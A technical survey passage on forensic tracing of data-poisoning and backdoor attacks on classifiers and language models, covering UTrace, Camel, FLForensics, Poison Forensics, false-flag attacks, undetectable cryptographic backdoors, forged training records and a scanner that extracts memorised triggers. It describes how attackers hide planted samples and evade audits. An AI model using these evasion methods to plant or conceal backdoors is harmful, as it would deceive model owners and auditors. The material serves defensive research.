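In the invented example, suppose five suppliers each contributed 2,000 samples to U, and 296 of the 320 suspects came from supplier A. If the suspects were a random draw from U, we would expect 64 from each supplier, with a standard deviation of about 7, so chance can't explain the 296 from supplier A.

The other 24 suspicious samples came from the other four suppliers, six from each. All 24 are harmless, but the investigator doesn't know that, and an owner who blamed every supplier on the list would blame all five. The engineers can test whether the 24 contribute to the error by retraining the classifier twice, once with only those 24 removed and once with only A's 296 removed. If the error remains in the first case and disappears in the second, they have no evidence against the other four suppliers.

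The figure of 64 assumes that all five suppliers delivered the same mix of labels, but every suspect is labeled "deer". If A had supplied 90% of the deer pictures in U, about 288 suspects would come from A by chance, and 296 would be unremarkable. The investigator should therefore compare A's share of the suspects with A's share of the deer pictures. This is especially important if the search tends to flag ordinary samples of the target class, as Poison Forensics did on unbalanced data.

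Counting also requires suppliers who each contributed a fairly large number of samples. If 10,000 people had each contributed one sample, the list would include 320 people, each with a count of one, and the counts would be no help in judging any of them.

### Innocent explanations

Even a count of 296 only supports the claim that the samples came through A. There are several ways that could happen without A meaning any harm:

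| What happened | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|
| Someone stole A's account or broke into A's computers | Unfamiliar logins, and whether A's own copies match the hashes |
| One labeller working for A did bad work | Whether the suspects all passed through that person |
| A got the pictures from someone else | Whether other customers of that source received the same files |
| Someone altered the samples after delivery | Whether a hash made on arrival matches the file used in training |
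| The owner's records name the wrong supplier | Delivery receipts that A has kept |

Shan and colleagues note that training data often passes through several layers of collectors, labellers and brokers, so the supplier identified from the suspicious samples may be only the last in a chain. They also consider tracing successful if it leads to a breached server, since the owner can then secure it.

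The owner needs to compare a hash taken when the data arrived with one taken at training to detect a change after delivery. CalTrain's encryption protects the samples between those two points, but it doesn't protect a participant whose own computer has been hacked. The attacker's samples would then pass every check and appear under that participant's name. Gu and colleagues expect some participants to be hacked and some to be careless about labels.

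A guilty supplier can claim that someone stole their account, so that claim needs evidence too. It would count against A if A had profited from the error or sent more pictures of the same kind after a warning.

The owner can pause A's deliveries without knowing A's intentions. The pause protects the next model if the problem lies with A, A's staff or A's sources. If the problem is in the owner's own systems, the pause costs A money without protecting the next model.

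### When the auditor cannot see the data

Hospitals or banks may want to train a classifier together without showing anyone their records. They can use secure multi-party computation, in which each data owner splits its data into pieces that reveal nothing individually and sends them to different servers. The servers train the model together without any of them seeing the data, so an auditor has no samples to inspect. Even a score for each sample could reveal whether a certain patient's record was in the training set, so the audit gives each data owner a single score instead.

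Lycklama and colleagues describe an algorithm called Camel that does this by unlearning. Camel makes the trained model unlearn one owner's data, using the same kind of undecided label as Poison Forensics, and then checks how the model's output for the misclassified input has changed. It repeats this for each owner and flags any whose result is far from typical.

This works well when one owner has planted all the samples. If several owners have planted copies of the same backdoor, removing one owner's data leaves the others' copies in place. Rose and colleagues prove a simple version of this. Suppose a share α of the data is clean, and the average loss on the whole is

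L(θ) = α L_clean(θ) + (1 − α) L_planted(θ)

If some models reach the lowest possible loss on both parts of the mixture at once, those models are exactly the best ones for the mixture at any α. Removing either of two malicious owners alone changes α but not which models are best, so the backdoor would survive exact retraining and both owners would be cleared.

Approximate unlearning does somewhat better because it trains against the backdoor. Suppose a model with ten classes gives the wrong label a probability close to 100% when the trigger is present, and clean data never contains the trigger. Under an idealised formula from the same analysis, if one malicious owner supplied all the planted samples, unlearning that owner's data lowers the probability to 10%. If four malicious owners supplied equal shares, unlearning one owner's data lowers it only to 77.5%. The loss then rises by about 0.25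 instead of 2.30, which is easier to confuse with ordinary variation between owners.

UTrace avoids unlearning. It calculates GAS scores, which compare the directions of two gradients, between the misclassified input and every training sample. Each owner's responsibility is the average of that owner's k highest scores:

sᵢ = (1/k) Σ (the k highest GAS scores among owner i's samples)

Averaging over all of an owner's samples would hide a small attack. If 5 of 5,000 samples are planted and score 0.9, while the rest average 0.1, the average is 0.1008. The average of the top five is 0.9 if no ordinary sample scores higher. A sample's GAS score at a given checkpoint also doesn't depend on how many copies of it other owners have, so spreading the planted samples across owners doesn't hide them the way averaging does.

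Rose and colleagues tested UTrace on ten attacks and four datasets of images, film reviews and Windows malware. Most tests had ten data owners with nearly the same mix of labels, one to four of whom were malicious. The table shows the share of malicious owners that each method flagged on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | UTrace, 1 malicious | UTrace, 4 malicious | Unlearning, 1 malicious | Unlearning, 4 malicious |
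|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| BadNets with noisy labels | 99.5% | 95.3% | 22.1% | 0% |
| Mislabelling a small group of similar pictures | 72.2% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 1.6% |
| Witches' Brew | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent, a clean-label backdoor | 35.3% | 0.2% | 79.4% | 9.4% |

The researchers designed the noisy version of BadNets to defeat unlearning. It makes the model much less confident in the wrong label, so there is less confidence to remove by unlearning the planted samples. On film reviews with four malicious owners, UTrace flagged 34% to 85% of those owners, while unlearning flagged at most 5%. But UTrace was worse than unlearning on Sleeper Agent, and neither method is dependable against clean-label attacks.

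With four malicious owners, UTrace ranked one of them first in every Witches' Brew trial, but it flagged none of them because no score passed the threshold for an accusation. In such a case, an investigator can still use the ranking to decide whom to examine first.

To set that threshold, the researchers trained models on clean data, scored the owners for the models' ordinary mistakes, and chose a value at which only 0.1% of those results would lead to a false accusation. If that rate applies to each owner separately, auditing 1,000 ordinary mistakes with ten owners would produce about ten false accusations. The threshold doesn't carry over perfectly to poisoned models. In one test with 20 owners, UTrace wrongly flagged 0.4% of the innocent ones. For ordinary BadNets, unlearning wrongly flagged up to 2.5%, compared with 0.02% for UTrace.

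UTrace can work after the data owners have deleted their data, because it stores a compressed gradient for each sample during training. On CIFAR-10 that was 64 numbers per sample at each of 50 checkpoints, or 160 million numbers. Calculating these gradients without revealing the data took 1,372 hours under the stricter of two security settings, about half the preparation time for Camel. Each trace then took three to four minutes on a fast local network and about six hours over a simulated long-distance connection.

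The main gap in these tests is that they gave the owners a nearly equal mix of labels. A children's hospital and a cancer clinic would have very different records, and an honest owner with most of the samples in the target class might look responsible for an attack on that class.

### Tracing participants in federated learning

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* presents FLForensics, a method designed for participants with very different data. In federated learning, a central server sends the current model to the participants, called clients. Each client trains the model a little on its own data and sends back an update, the list of changes to the weights. The server combines the updates, usually by averaging them, and starts the next round.

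The server has no access to the data, but it can identify who sent each update. In FLForensics, the server stored the model and all the updates from every tenth round. This produced 150 checkpoints for CIFAR-10 and took up 15 GB for 100 clients. These records could expose private information if someone broke into the server later.

After an error, the server calculates a score for each client:

sᵢ = −Σ ηₜ ∇L(x, ŷ, θₜ) · gᵢₜ, over the stored rounds t

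Here gᵢₜ is client i's update in round t. This is the checkpoint version of TracIn with a client's update in place of a sample's gradient. A positive score means the client's updates pushed the model towards the wrong label ŷ. The server also calculates a score s′ for a random comparison input. Malicious clients score low on this input, while honest clients with many pictures of the target class score high.

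The server groups clients with similar pairs of scores and drops every group whose average s is not positive. It then compares each remaining group's ratio of s′ to s with the ratio for all of them together. Here is an invented example:

| Group | Clients | Average s | Average s′ | s′ / s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 20 | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | Accused |
| Honest, many target-class pictures | 10 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | Cleared |
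| Other honest clients | 70 | −2 | −1 | – | Dropped |

The combined ratio for the first two groups is (20 × 1 + 10 × 6) / (20 × 10 + 10 × 6) = 0.31. The malicious group's ratio is below this value and the honest group's is above it.

Under this rule, FLForensics will accuse somebody whenever any group has a positive average s, even if the error was harmless. This happens because the combined ratio is a weighted average of the groups' ratios, so at least one group is always at or below it. The server therefore has to run the separate test for harmless errors first, and that test occasionally raises false alarms.

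**The guarantee.** The paper proves that a malicious client's gap s′ − s is never larger than an honest client's. The proof assumes that:

1. In every stored round, a malicious client's update on its own would leave the loss on the attack input, measured against the attacker's label, no higher than an honest client's update would.
2. For an ordinary input from the target class, the malicious client's update would leave the loss no lower.
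3. The loss changes in a straight line over the size of one update.
4. Every client takes part in every stored round.
5. The comparison input is a real picture of the target class.

With a straight-line loss, the malicious client's s is at least as high as the honest client's under the first assumption, and its s′ is at most as high under the second. Subtracting gives the result. The definition of a malicious client therefore already contains most of the conclusion. The inequalities also allow ties, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the two kinds of client will differ enough to be told apart. The main experiments used random inputs for comparison, which the fifth assumption excludes.

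An attacker can violate the first assumption by behaving honestly in some rounds. When malicious clients attacked with a probability of 50% in each round, FLForensics missed 10% of them, and the attack still succeeded 54.5% of the time. FLForensics caught all the malicious clients when they attacked in every second or every fifth round, but that test was less fair than the random one. The server saved a checkpoint every tenth round, so if both schedules counted from the same round, every checkpoint fell on a round with an attack.

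The researchers tried three attacks on each of five datasets, with 20% of the clients malicious. FLForensics classified every client correctly in 11 of the 15 combinations. In each of the other four, it wrongly flagged at most 3 of the 80 honest clients and missed at most one malicious client in eight. On a separate clean-label attack, it found all the malicious clients but also flagged 5 of the 80 honest ones.

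The comparison input made a large difference. Without it, FLForensics accused 10 of 80 honest clients in the main CIFAR-10 test. The accused were probably the ten clients with the most pictures of the target class, because the researchers had divided the 100 clients into groups of ten and given each group half the pictures of one class.

These results are strong, but each dataset's figures come from one randomly chosen attack input per attack. Even if none of 80 clients were falsely accused, the true rate of false accusations could still be a few percent.

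Knowing which client sent an update also doesn't show who was behind it. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients* uses "malicious client" for both fake participants and genuine ones that an attacker has taken over. The owner of a hacked phone would count as malicious in every figure above. It is reasonable to exclude that phone from training, but not to punish its owner.

### Errors staged to blame someone else

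Everything so far assumes that nobody staged the error. Someone could stage one so that the search leads to an innocent supplier, perhaps to damage a competitor. Shan and colleagues call this a "false flag" attack and acknowledge that their method can be vulnerable to it.

They reply that nobody should assign blame without reliable provenance records, and that a person should confirm the result before any lasting decision. They add that staging such an error would be harder than an ordinary attack because the attacker would need access to the training data, but they didn't test how much harder. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients* also leaves deliberately chosen errors to future work.

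Tamper-resistant records are necessary because they prevent someone from moving planted samples into another supplier's name. But they don't protect an innocent supplier from a staged error, in which the records can be completely accurate because that supplier did deliver the samples that the search returns. Shan and colleagues describe trustworthy provenance for training data as an open problem.

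Retraining may not expose the trick either. Suppose an honest supplier has mislabelled some trucks in snow as "deer", and a competitor finds this out and reports a photograph of a snowy truck. The error will disappear when the classifier is retrained without the supplier's samples, because they did cause it. The competitor is right that the samples caused the error and that the supplier delivered them, but wrong that the supplier did so intentionally.

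Human confirmation can catch this, but only if the reviewer sees more than the list of samples. The reviewer should ask who reported the error, how they came across that input, and who would gain from the accusation. Cryptographic receipts like those in Arc can rule out invented reports by showing that the model received the input and gave that answer, but they can't show why somebody chose the input.

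So the reply from Shan and colleagues is enough to stop an owner from punishing a supplier based on a search alone, but it doesn't show how to recognise a staged error. Collecting several error events from unrelated users would help more, since one person would find it harder to stage them all. Rose and colleagues suggest that more error events might also improve tracing for clean-label attacks, where a single event often gave too weak a signal to flag anyone.

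## What a search of the training data can miss

An attacker who expects an audit may find it easier to make the search fail than to frame another supplier. A search can succeed only if the planted samples differ measurably from ordinary ones, the error came from the data, and the owner still has all the data and has the resources to search it. Attackers, and sometimes dishonest owners, can undermine each of these conditions.

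### Planted samples made to blend in

In 2022, Shan and colleagues tested Poison Forensics against an attacker who can read all the training data, knows how the search calculates each sample's position on its map, and can change each input value by up to 10%. They tried three ways to disrupt the clustering. Disguising moves the planted samples closer to ordinary ones on the map, padding adds harmless samples in the gap between them, and splitting separates the planted samples into two groups. For disguising and padding, the table shows the strongest version the researchers reported in which the attack still sometimes worked.

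| Countermeasure | Attack | Attack success | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguising | Trojan backdoor, VGGFace | 99.5% → 28.3% | 99.5% → 95.9% | 98.9% → 96.7% |
| Disguising | Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10 | 86.1% → 8.7% | 98.4% → 95.9% | 96.8% → 95.1% |
| Padding | Trojan backdoor, VGGFace | 99.8% → 21.0% | 99.8% → 94.1% | 99.9% → 98.7% |
| Padding | Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10 | 86.1% → 13.1% | 98.4% → 94.3% | 96.8% → 96.6% |
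| Splitting | Trojan backdoor, VGGFace | 99.8% → 97.1% | 99.8% → 97.3% | 99.9% → 96.9% |

The search worked well, though not quite as well as the paper's summary suggests. The summary gives the largest loss as under 4%, but padding the Trojan attack lowered precision by 5.7 points. The share of harmless samples on the list rose from 0.2% to 5.9%, which matters if the list is used to support an accusation. Some of those samples may have been the attacker's own padding, which would still lead to the right supplier.

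Disguising and padding also made the attack less effective, and doing more of either stopped it from working. This is a strong deterrent for an attack on a single picture, since the attacker can't try again until the owner retrains, but a weaker one for a backdoor, which the attacker can try repeatedly. If each triggered input works 21% of the time, independently of the others, an attacker who tries five has a 69% chance that at least one succeeds.

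Splitting barely weakened the backdoor, but the attacker could move the two groups only a limited distance apart. The researchers think this is because both groups teach the model the same trigger and the same label. Overlapping two backdoors in one input didn't help the attacker either. Even when the attacker could plant up to half of the training set, precision stayed above 95% and recall above 92%.

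*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* reports a similar trial for GAS, using the clean-label attack on which GAS had done worst. The attacker designed the planted pictures to both cause the error and have low GAS scores. Calculating exact GAS scores during the design is infeasible, so the attacker approximated them. The area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.73 to 0.68.

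Memory limits forced the researchers to plant 40 pictures instead of 50 and to simplify the attack in other ways, which lowered its success rate from 77.9% to 64.3%. Adding the evasion seems to have reduced the success rate very little further, to an average of 63.1% across the four pairs of classes. The repair loop still ended every error it started from, but on average it removed only 40% of the planted pictures. For frogs mislabelled as deer, it removed 17.5%, or about 7 of the 40, so an investigator would have missed most of them.

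The prototype audit that Dey and Islam tested got much worse when the attacker targeted it, catching only 1.4% of the false labels. The attacker could place 579 false labels that this audit would miss, compared with 5 for the simple neighbour test. The neighbour test has only 21 possible scores, which gives an attacker little room for fine adjustments.

An attacker's room also depends on the classes. Dey and Islam counted the pictures in one class that could take another class's label without conflicting with the labels of most of their neighbours. By this measure, 265 dogs could be labelled as cats, but no trucks could be labelled as deer. When they made the truck attacker stay below that threshold of conflict, attack success fell from 99.9% to 0.2%. An owner with checked labels can make this count before any attack. The count is zero for 29 of the 90 ordered pairs of classes in CIFAR-10,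 though Dey and Islam ran the attack on only one of these.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the defenders designed most of the attacks. One exception is TaCT, a published backdoor that works only on certain kinds of pictures and makes planted and ordinary samples hard to separate by their features. It lowered Poison Forensics's performance by less than four points, but its inventors designed it to defeat other defences. Rose and colleagues later built a noisy version of BadNets to defeat unlearning. Poison Forensics relies on unlearning, so it may also be vulnerable to this kind of attack, which its 2022 trials didn't include.

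The best reply is that attackers can't change planted samples once the owner has stored them, while investigators can run several searches on them, including ones invented after the attack. Shan and colleagues make a related argument that tracing can deter attackers, because they can keep trying to get past a filter, but a single successful trace may be enough to identify them.

### Causes outside the training data

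Shan and colleagues assume that the attacker controls only some of the training data. Someone with more access, such as a dishonest employee or a company hired to train the model, can leave the data alone and instead edit the finished weights or interfere with the training run. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) describe work by Shumailov and colleagues showing that an attacker who chooses only the order of the samples can slow learning, stop it, or teach the model behaviour that nothing in the dataset contains. An attacker may also choose the random numbers that training uses.

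In these cases U contains no planted samples, but a search may still return suspects, because some samples will always rank highest. If engineers remove the suspects and retrain with new seeds, the error disappears, as it would have done whichever samples they removed, and the owner may blame innocent suppliers. Engineers could catch the mistake by also retraining with random samples removed, or with nothing removed, because the error would disappear in those runs too.

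Repeating the recorded training run, with the same order and the same random numbers, helps to narrow down the cause:

| Real cause | Retraining on all the stored data with new seeds | Repeating the recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| Planted samples still in U | Error usually returns | Weights match F |
| Planted samples that someone has since deleted | Error usually disappears | Some recorded samples are missing |
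| Weights edited after training | Error usually disappears | Weights don't match F |
| Order or random numbers chosen by an attacker | Error usually disappears | Weights match F |
| An honest but unlucky run | Error often disappears | Weights match F |

The table is reliable only if the records are honest and engineers can repeat the run. *AI Integrity* warns that training is often not exactly repeatable, and that auditors who can't reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play. It recommends checking regularly that the model in use has the same hash as an approved reference copy, which would catch weights edited after approval. During training, the weights keep changing, so there is no fixed copy to compare with. Storing every step would help, but would take an enormous amount of space for a large model.

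Neither test distinguishes between the last two causes in the table. To do that, an investigator would need to know who chose the order and the random numbers, and how.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that examining the model may not help either. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key and, for a fee, tells applicants how to change a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves the loan.

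Let h be a classifier from honest training and h̃ one with a backdoor. Anyone with the key can turn an input x into a very similar input x′ for which h̃ gives a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A that doesn't have the key,

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| is negligible

Here A outputs 1 when it classifies the model as backdoored. The formula means that A outputs 1 almost equally often for models with and without a backdoor. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, and "negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any such power.

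The paper proves two main results, which protect the attacker in different ways.

The first method works on any classifier. The attacker modifies the model using a digital signature scheme, a tool normally used to prove who sent a message. If the scheme is secure, someone who can only send inputs to the model and read its answers cannot feasibly find an input on which it differs from the original. Seeing existing backdoored inputs doesn't help anyone make a new one. This would frustrate an investigator who hoped to recover a trigger from a few error events and use it to test a repair. These guarantees don't cover someone who can read the model's code.

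The second result does apply to someone who can see the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The training company uses the agreed data and follows the agreed procedure but chooses the random numbers dishonestly, and no efficient test can detect this. The proof assumes that Continuous Learning With Errors is a hard problem, which follows if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. The proof covers random Fourier features, a method in which training fits only a final layer on top of randomly chosen features. A similar result covers simple networks with one hidden layer and rests on a different assumption.

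The theorem therefore doesn't show that every deep network can hide a backdoor this well, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave other popular training methods as an open question. But unless the theorem's assumptions about hard problems are false, no efficient inspection can certify that models of the kinds it covers are clean.

An investigator who has an error to examine is in a slightly better position, because the theorem concerns people who have no backdoored input. If the investigator gives the input to a baseline trained with untampered random numbers, its answer may well differ from the classifier's. But somebody has changed the input slightly to get a different answer, so it would look like an ordinary evasion attack. The investigator would probably conclude that it was one, and nobody would suspect the training company.

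Prevention is more promising than detection here. The bank could supply the random numbers itself, or several servers could generate them together, which works as long as at least one server is honest. The company would then have to prove that it used them correctly, which takes much more computation than training alone. This helps less if the company also designs the training procedure.

Two remedies that take less work are also less reliable. Further training may not remove the backdoors based on signatures. Adding random noise to inputs can disrupt a backdoor if the owner knows how large the attacker's changes are, but an attacker who knows about the noise can make larger changes.

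**Why ordinary poisoning is different.** Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved in October 2026 that attackers can't get this kind of protection if the backdoor enters only through the labels of poisoned samples. Let V be the attacker's rule for which inputs count as triggers, and S the labelled samples that teach it to the model. If training on S works, the resulting model is itself a program that recognises triggers. If it misses a share ε₁ of the triggers and responds wrongly to a share ε₀ of other inputs, then

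Pr[model's response ≠ V(x)] ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁)

A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training and learn the rule equally well, so the attacker can't train a classifier to follow a rule that this defender would be unable to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two secret rules about sequences of 16 numbers. The easy rule depended on a single position, and the hard one combined all 16. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. On the hard rule, both sets of models did about as well as guessing. The attacker's models had memorised many of the training examples without learning the rule.

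This is good news for investigators, but it doesn't make tracing easy, because the defender needs many representative examples of triggered inputs and an investigator may have only one. Kaneko partly made up for this shortage by using an existing method to search a backdoored model for likely triggers. The resulting examples were good enough when the trigger required up to about eight phrases together, but most attempts failed when it required ten.

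The proof also does not cover attacks that tailor the planted inputs to a secret key. Clean-label attacks tailor their inputs too, but Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has done so to get cryptographic protection. Recovering the rule also does not necessarily identify the samples, since a trigger like FLIP's never appears in the training data.

### Deleted samples and forged histories

Planted samples that caused the error may be gone by the time anyone looks. A supplier may have withdrawn them, a privacy request may have required their deletion, or the attacker may have removed them after training. A search of the remaining data will then find nothing or, worse, return ordinary samples that resemble the missing ones.

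A provenance record made before training would reveal the deletion and show whom to ask for copies, but it can't bring the samples back.

A more basic problem is that different training data can produce the same model weights. Thudi and colleagues studied this in the context of privacy law, where a company may have to show that its model no longer depends on somebody's data. A training step uses only the average gradient of a small batch of samples. Suppose a model has one weight. A batch with gradients 2 and 4 moves that weight as far as a batch with gradients 1 and 5, so nobody can tell from the new weight which batch was used.

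Real models have millions of weights, so an exact match is much harder to find. But anyone who checks a training record has to allow for small differences, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware. The checker starts from one recorded checkpoint, repeats the next step with the recorded batch, and accepts the step if

‖wₜ − w′ₜ‖ ≤ ε

where wₜ is the recorded result, w′ₜ is the repeated one, and ε is the allowed difference. Thudi and colleagues call two datasets forgeable if one can replace the other while every step stays within such a limit. They showed that this is possible for standard models and datasets. They concluded that even a complete record of the weights during training can't prove that a particular sample wasn't used.

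A dishonest owner could exploit this by producing a record that replaces the planted samples with harmless ones. The record might pass a check of every step, and the investigator would then search a dataset that never contained the cause.

Other training sets might have given the same weights, so the investigator needs evidence about the training set that doesn't come from the weights. The error still has a definite cause, because F was trained on one particular set of samples.

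*The Measure of Deception* (2025) argues that batches capable of forging a step are vanishingly rare under any realistic distribution of data. A forger would therefore need very unusual samples, which an auditor could look for by testing whether the recorded batches resemble ordinary data. The two papers are easier to reconcile if the possibility of forgery depends on ε, since exact forgeries may be extremely rare while approximate ones are still possible. A small ε makes forgery harder, but it may also rule out honest records made on different hardware.

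An investigator can also check the record by retraining with new seeds. The replacement samples only have to imitate the original steps from the original weights, in the original order, so they would probably not recreate the backdoor in a new run. The error would then disappear, giving the investigator a reason to doubt the record. A more dependable solution is for the owner to give an outside party hashes of the dataset and the planned batches before training, when nobody has a motive to change the record. Nobody can then substitute a different record after an error.

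Owners can also deceive people about the repair. *Proof of Unlearning* (2022) describes a server operator who claims to have deleted data but still answers with the model trained on it, and keeps a second model to show auditors. Anyone checking a repair should therefore replay the error event on the live service, preferably with other triggered inputs, as well as on the model file the company hands over.

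### When there is too much data to inspect

Searching 50,000 pictures takes minutes, but large language models train on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). *AI Integrity* cites a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Since the number of documents needed hardly grows with the model, they make up a smaller share of a larger training set.

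Reading a random sample of a training set this large is very unlikely to turn up a planted document. Suppose a model with 13 billion weights trains on 20 tokens per weight, documents average 1,150 tokens, and 250 of the documents are planted. The training set then has about 226 million documents, and somebody who reads 1,000 of them at random has about a 0.1% chance of seeing even one planted document.

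Automatic filters have difficulty too. *AI Integrity* imagines a model with 5 trillion weights and 100 trillion training tokens. The 250 documents contain about 287,500 tokens. If a filter catches a share r of the planted text, the attacker has to supply

287,500 / (1 − r) tokens

for enough to get through. With a filter that catches 99.9%, that is about 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the training set. With one that catches 99%, it is 29 million.

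The calculation assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a model nearly 400 times as large as the biggest one tested. It also understates how useful filters are. A filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned documents raises the number the attacker needs from 250 to 250,000. Adding that many without attracting attention is much harder, and it gives an investigator far more to find.

The calculation ignores false alarms, so in this respect it overstates how well filters work. If the filter also removes 0.1% of harmless text, it discards 100 billion harmless tokens, or about 350 for every planted token it catches. A model builder might accept losing that much text, but the list of removed documents would be almost useless as evidence against anyone.

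Methods that trace errors through gradients also require a lot of computation for large language models. These models often see most of their training text only once, so calculating a full gradient for every document at one checkpoint takes about as much computation as the original training. Using ten checkpoints takes ten times as much. Poison Forensics needs less computation because it uses gradients only for the last layer, but it still has to run all the text through the model before it can begin clustering. Repeated retraining is impractical for most owners.

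An investigator can avoid much of this work by using the error to guide the search. *AI Integrity* lists finding the training samples behind a known bad behaviour as an open problem, but describes it as more manageable than filtering out every kind of poison. CodeTracer already does this for unsafe code, though only in fine-tuning data, which is much smaller than the full training set.

A search of the training data finds planted text only if that text resembles the behaviour it causes. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that some poisoned text kept its effect through all 11 data-level defences they tried, although they poisoned the whole dataset in their main tests.

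### Recovering planted text from the model

If the data is too large to search, an investigator may be able to start with the model instead. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that language models with backdoors tend to memorise the poisoned examples that planted the backdoor. When researchers prompted such a model with the special markers that normally structure a chat, it often produced fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. The output matched the poisoned examples more closely than it matched the ordinary training data.

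Microsoft built a scanner that extracts this memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases, and ranks them as possible triggers. The ranking uses two other signs of a backdoor. A trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, and it makes the output much more predictable. Parts of a trigger often activate the backdoor too, and in some models a single token was enough, so the scanner doesn't need an exact match.

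The scanner needs no training data, no further training and no advance knowledge of what the backdoor does. Microsoft tested it on clean models and on models the researchers had backdoored, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights, and reported few false alarms. An investigator could then search the training data for the recovered phrases, which takes far less compute than calculating gradients for every document.

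The method needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can reach only through a company's website or programming interface. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and less well for a backdoor that makes a model write many different kinds of insecure code. Microsoft hasn't tested it on models that also handle images. An image classifier can't produce its training samples this way, because it outputs only a label or a set of scores.

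A matching document also may not have caused the error. If the attacker chose a common phrase, it may appear in thousands of harmless documents. If the suspicious documents came from a small fine-tuning set, the owner can often retrain without them and see whether the trigger still works. If they came from the main training set, unlearning may be the only practical test.
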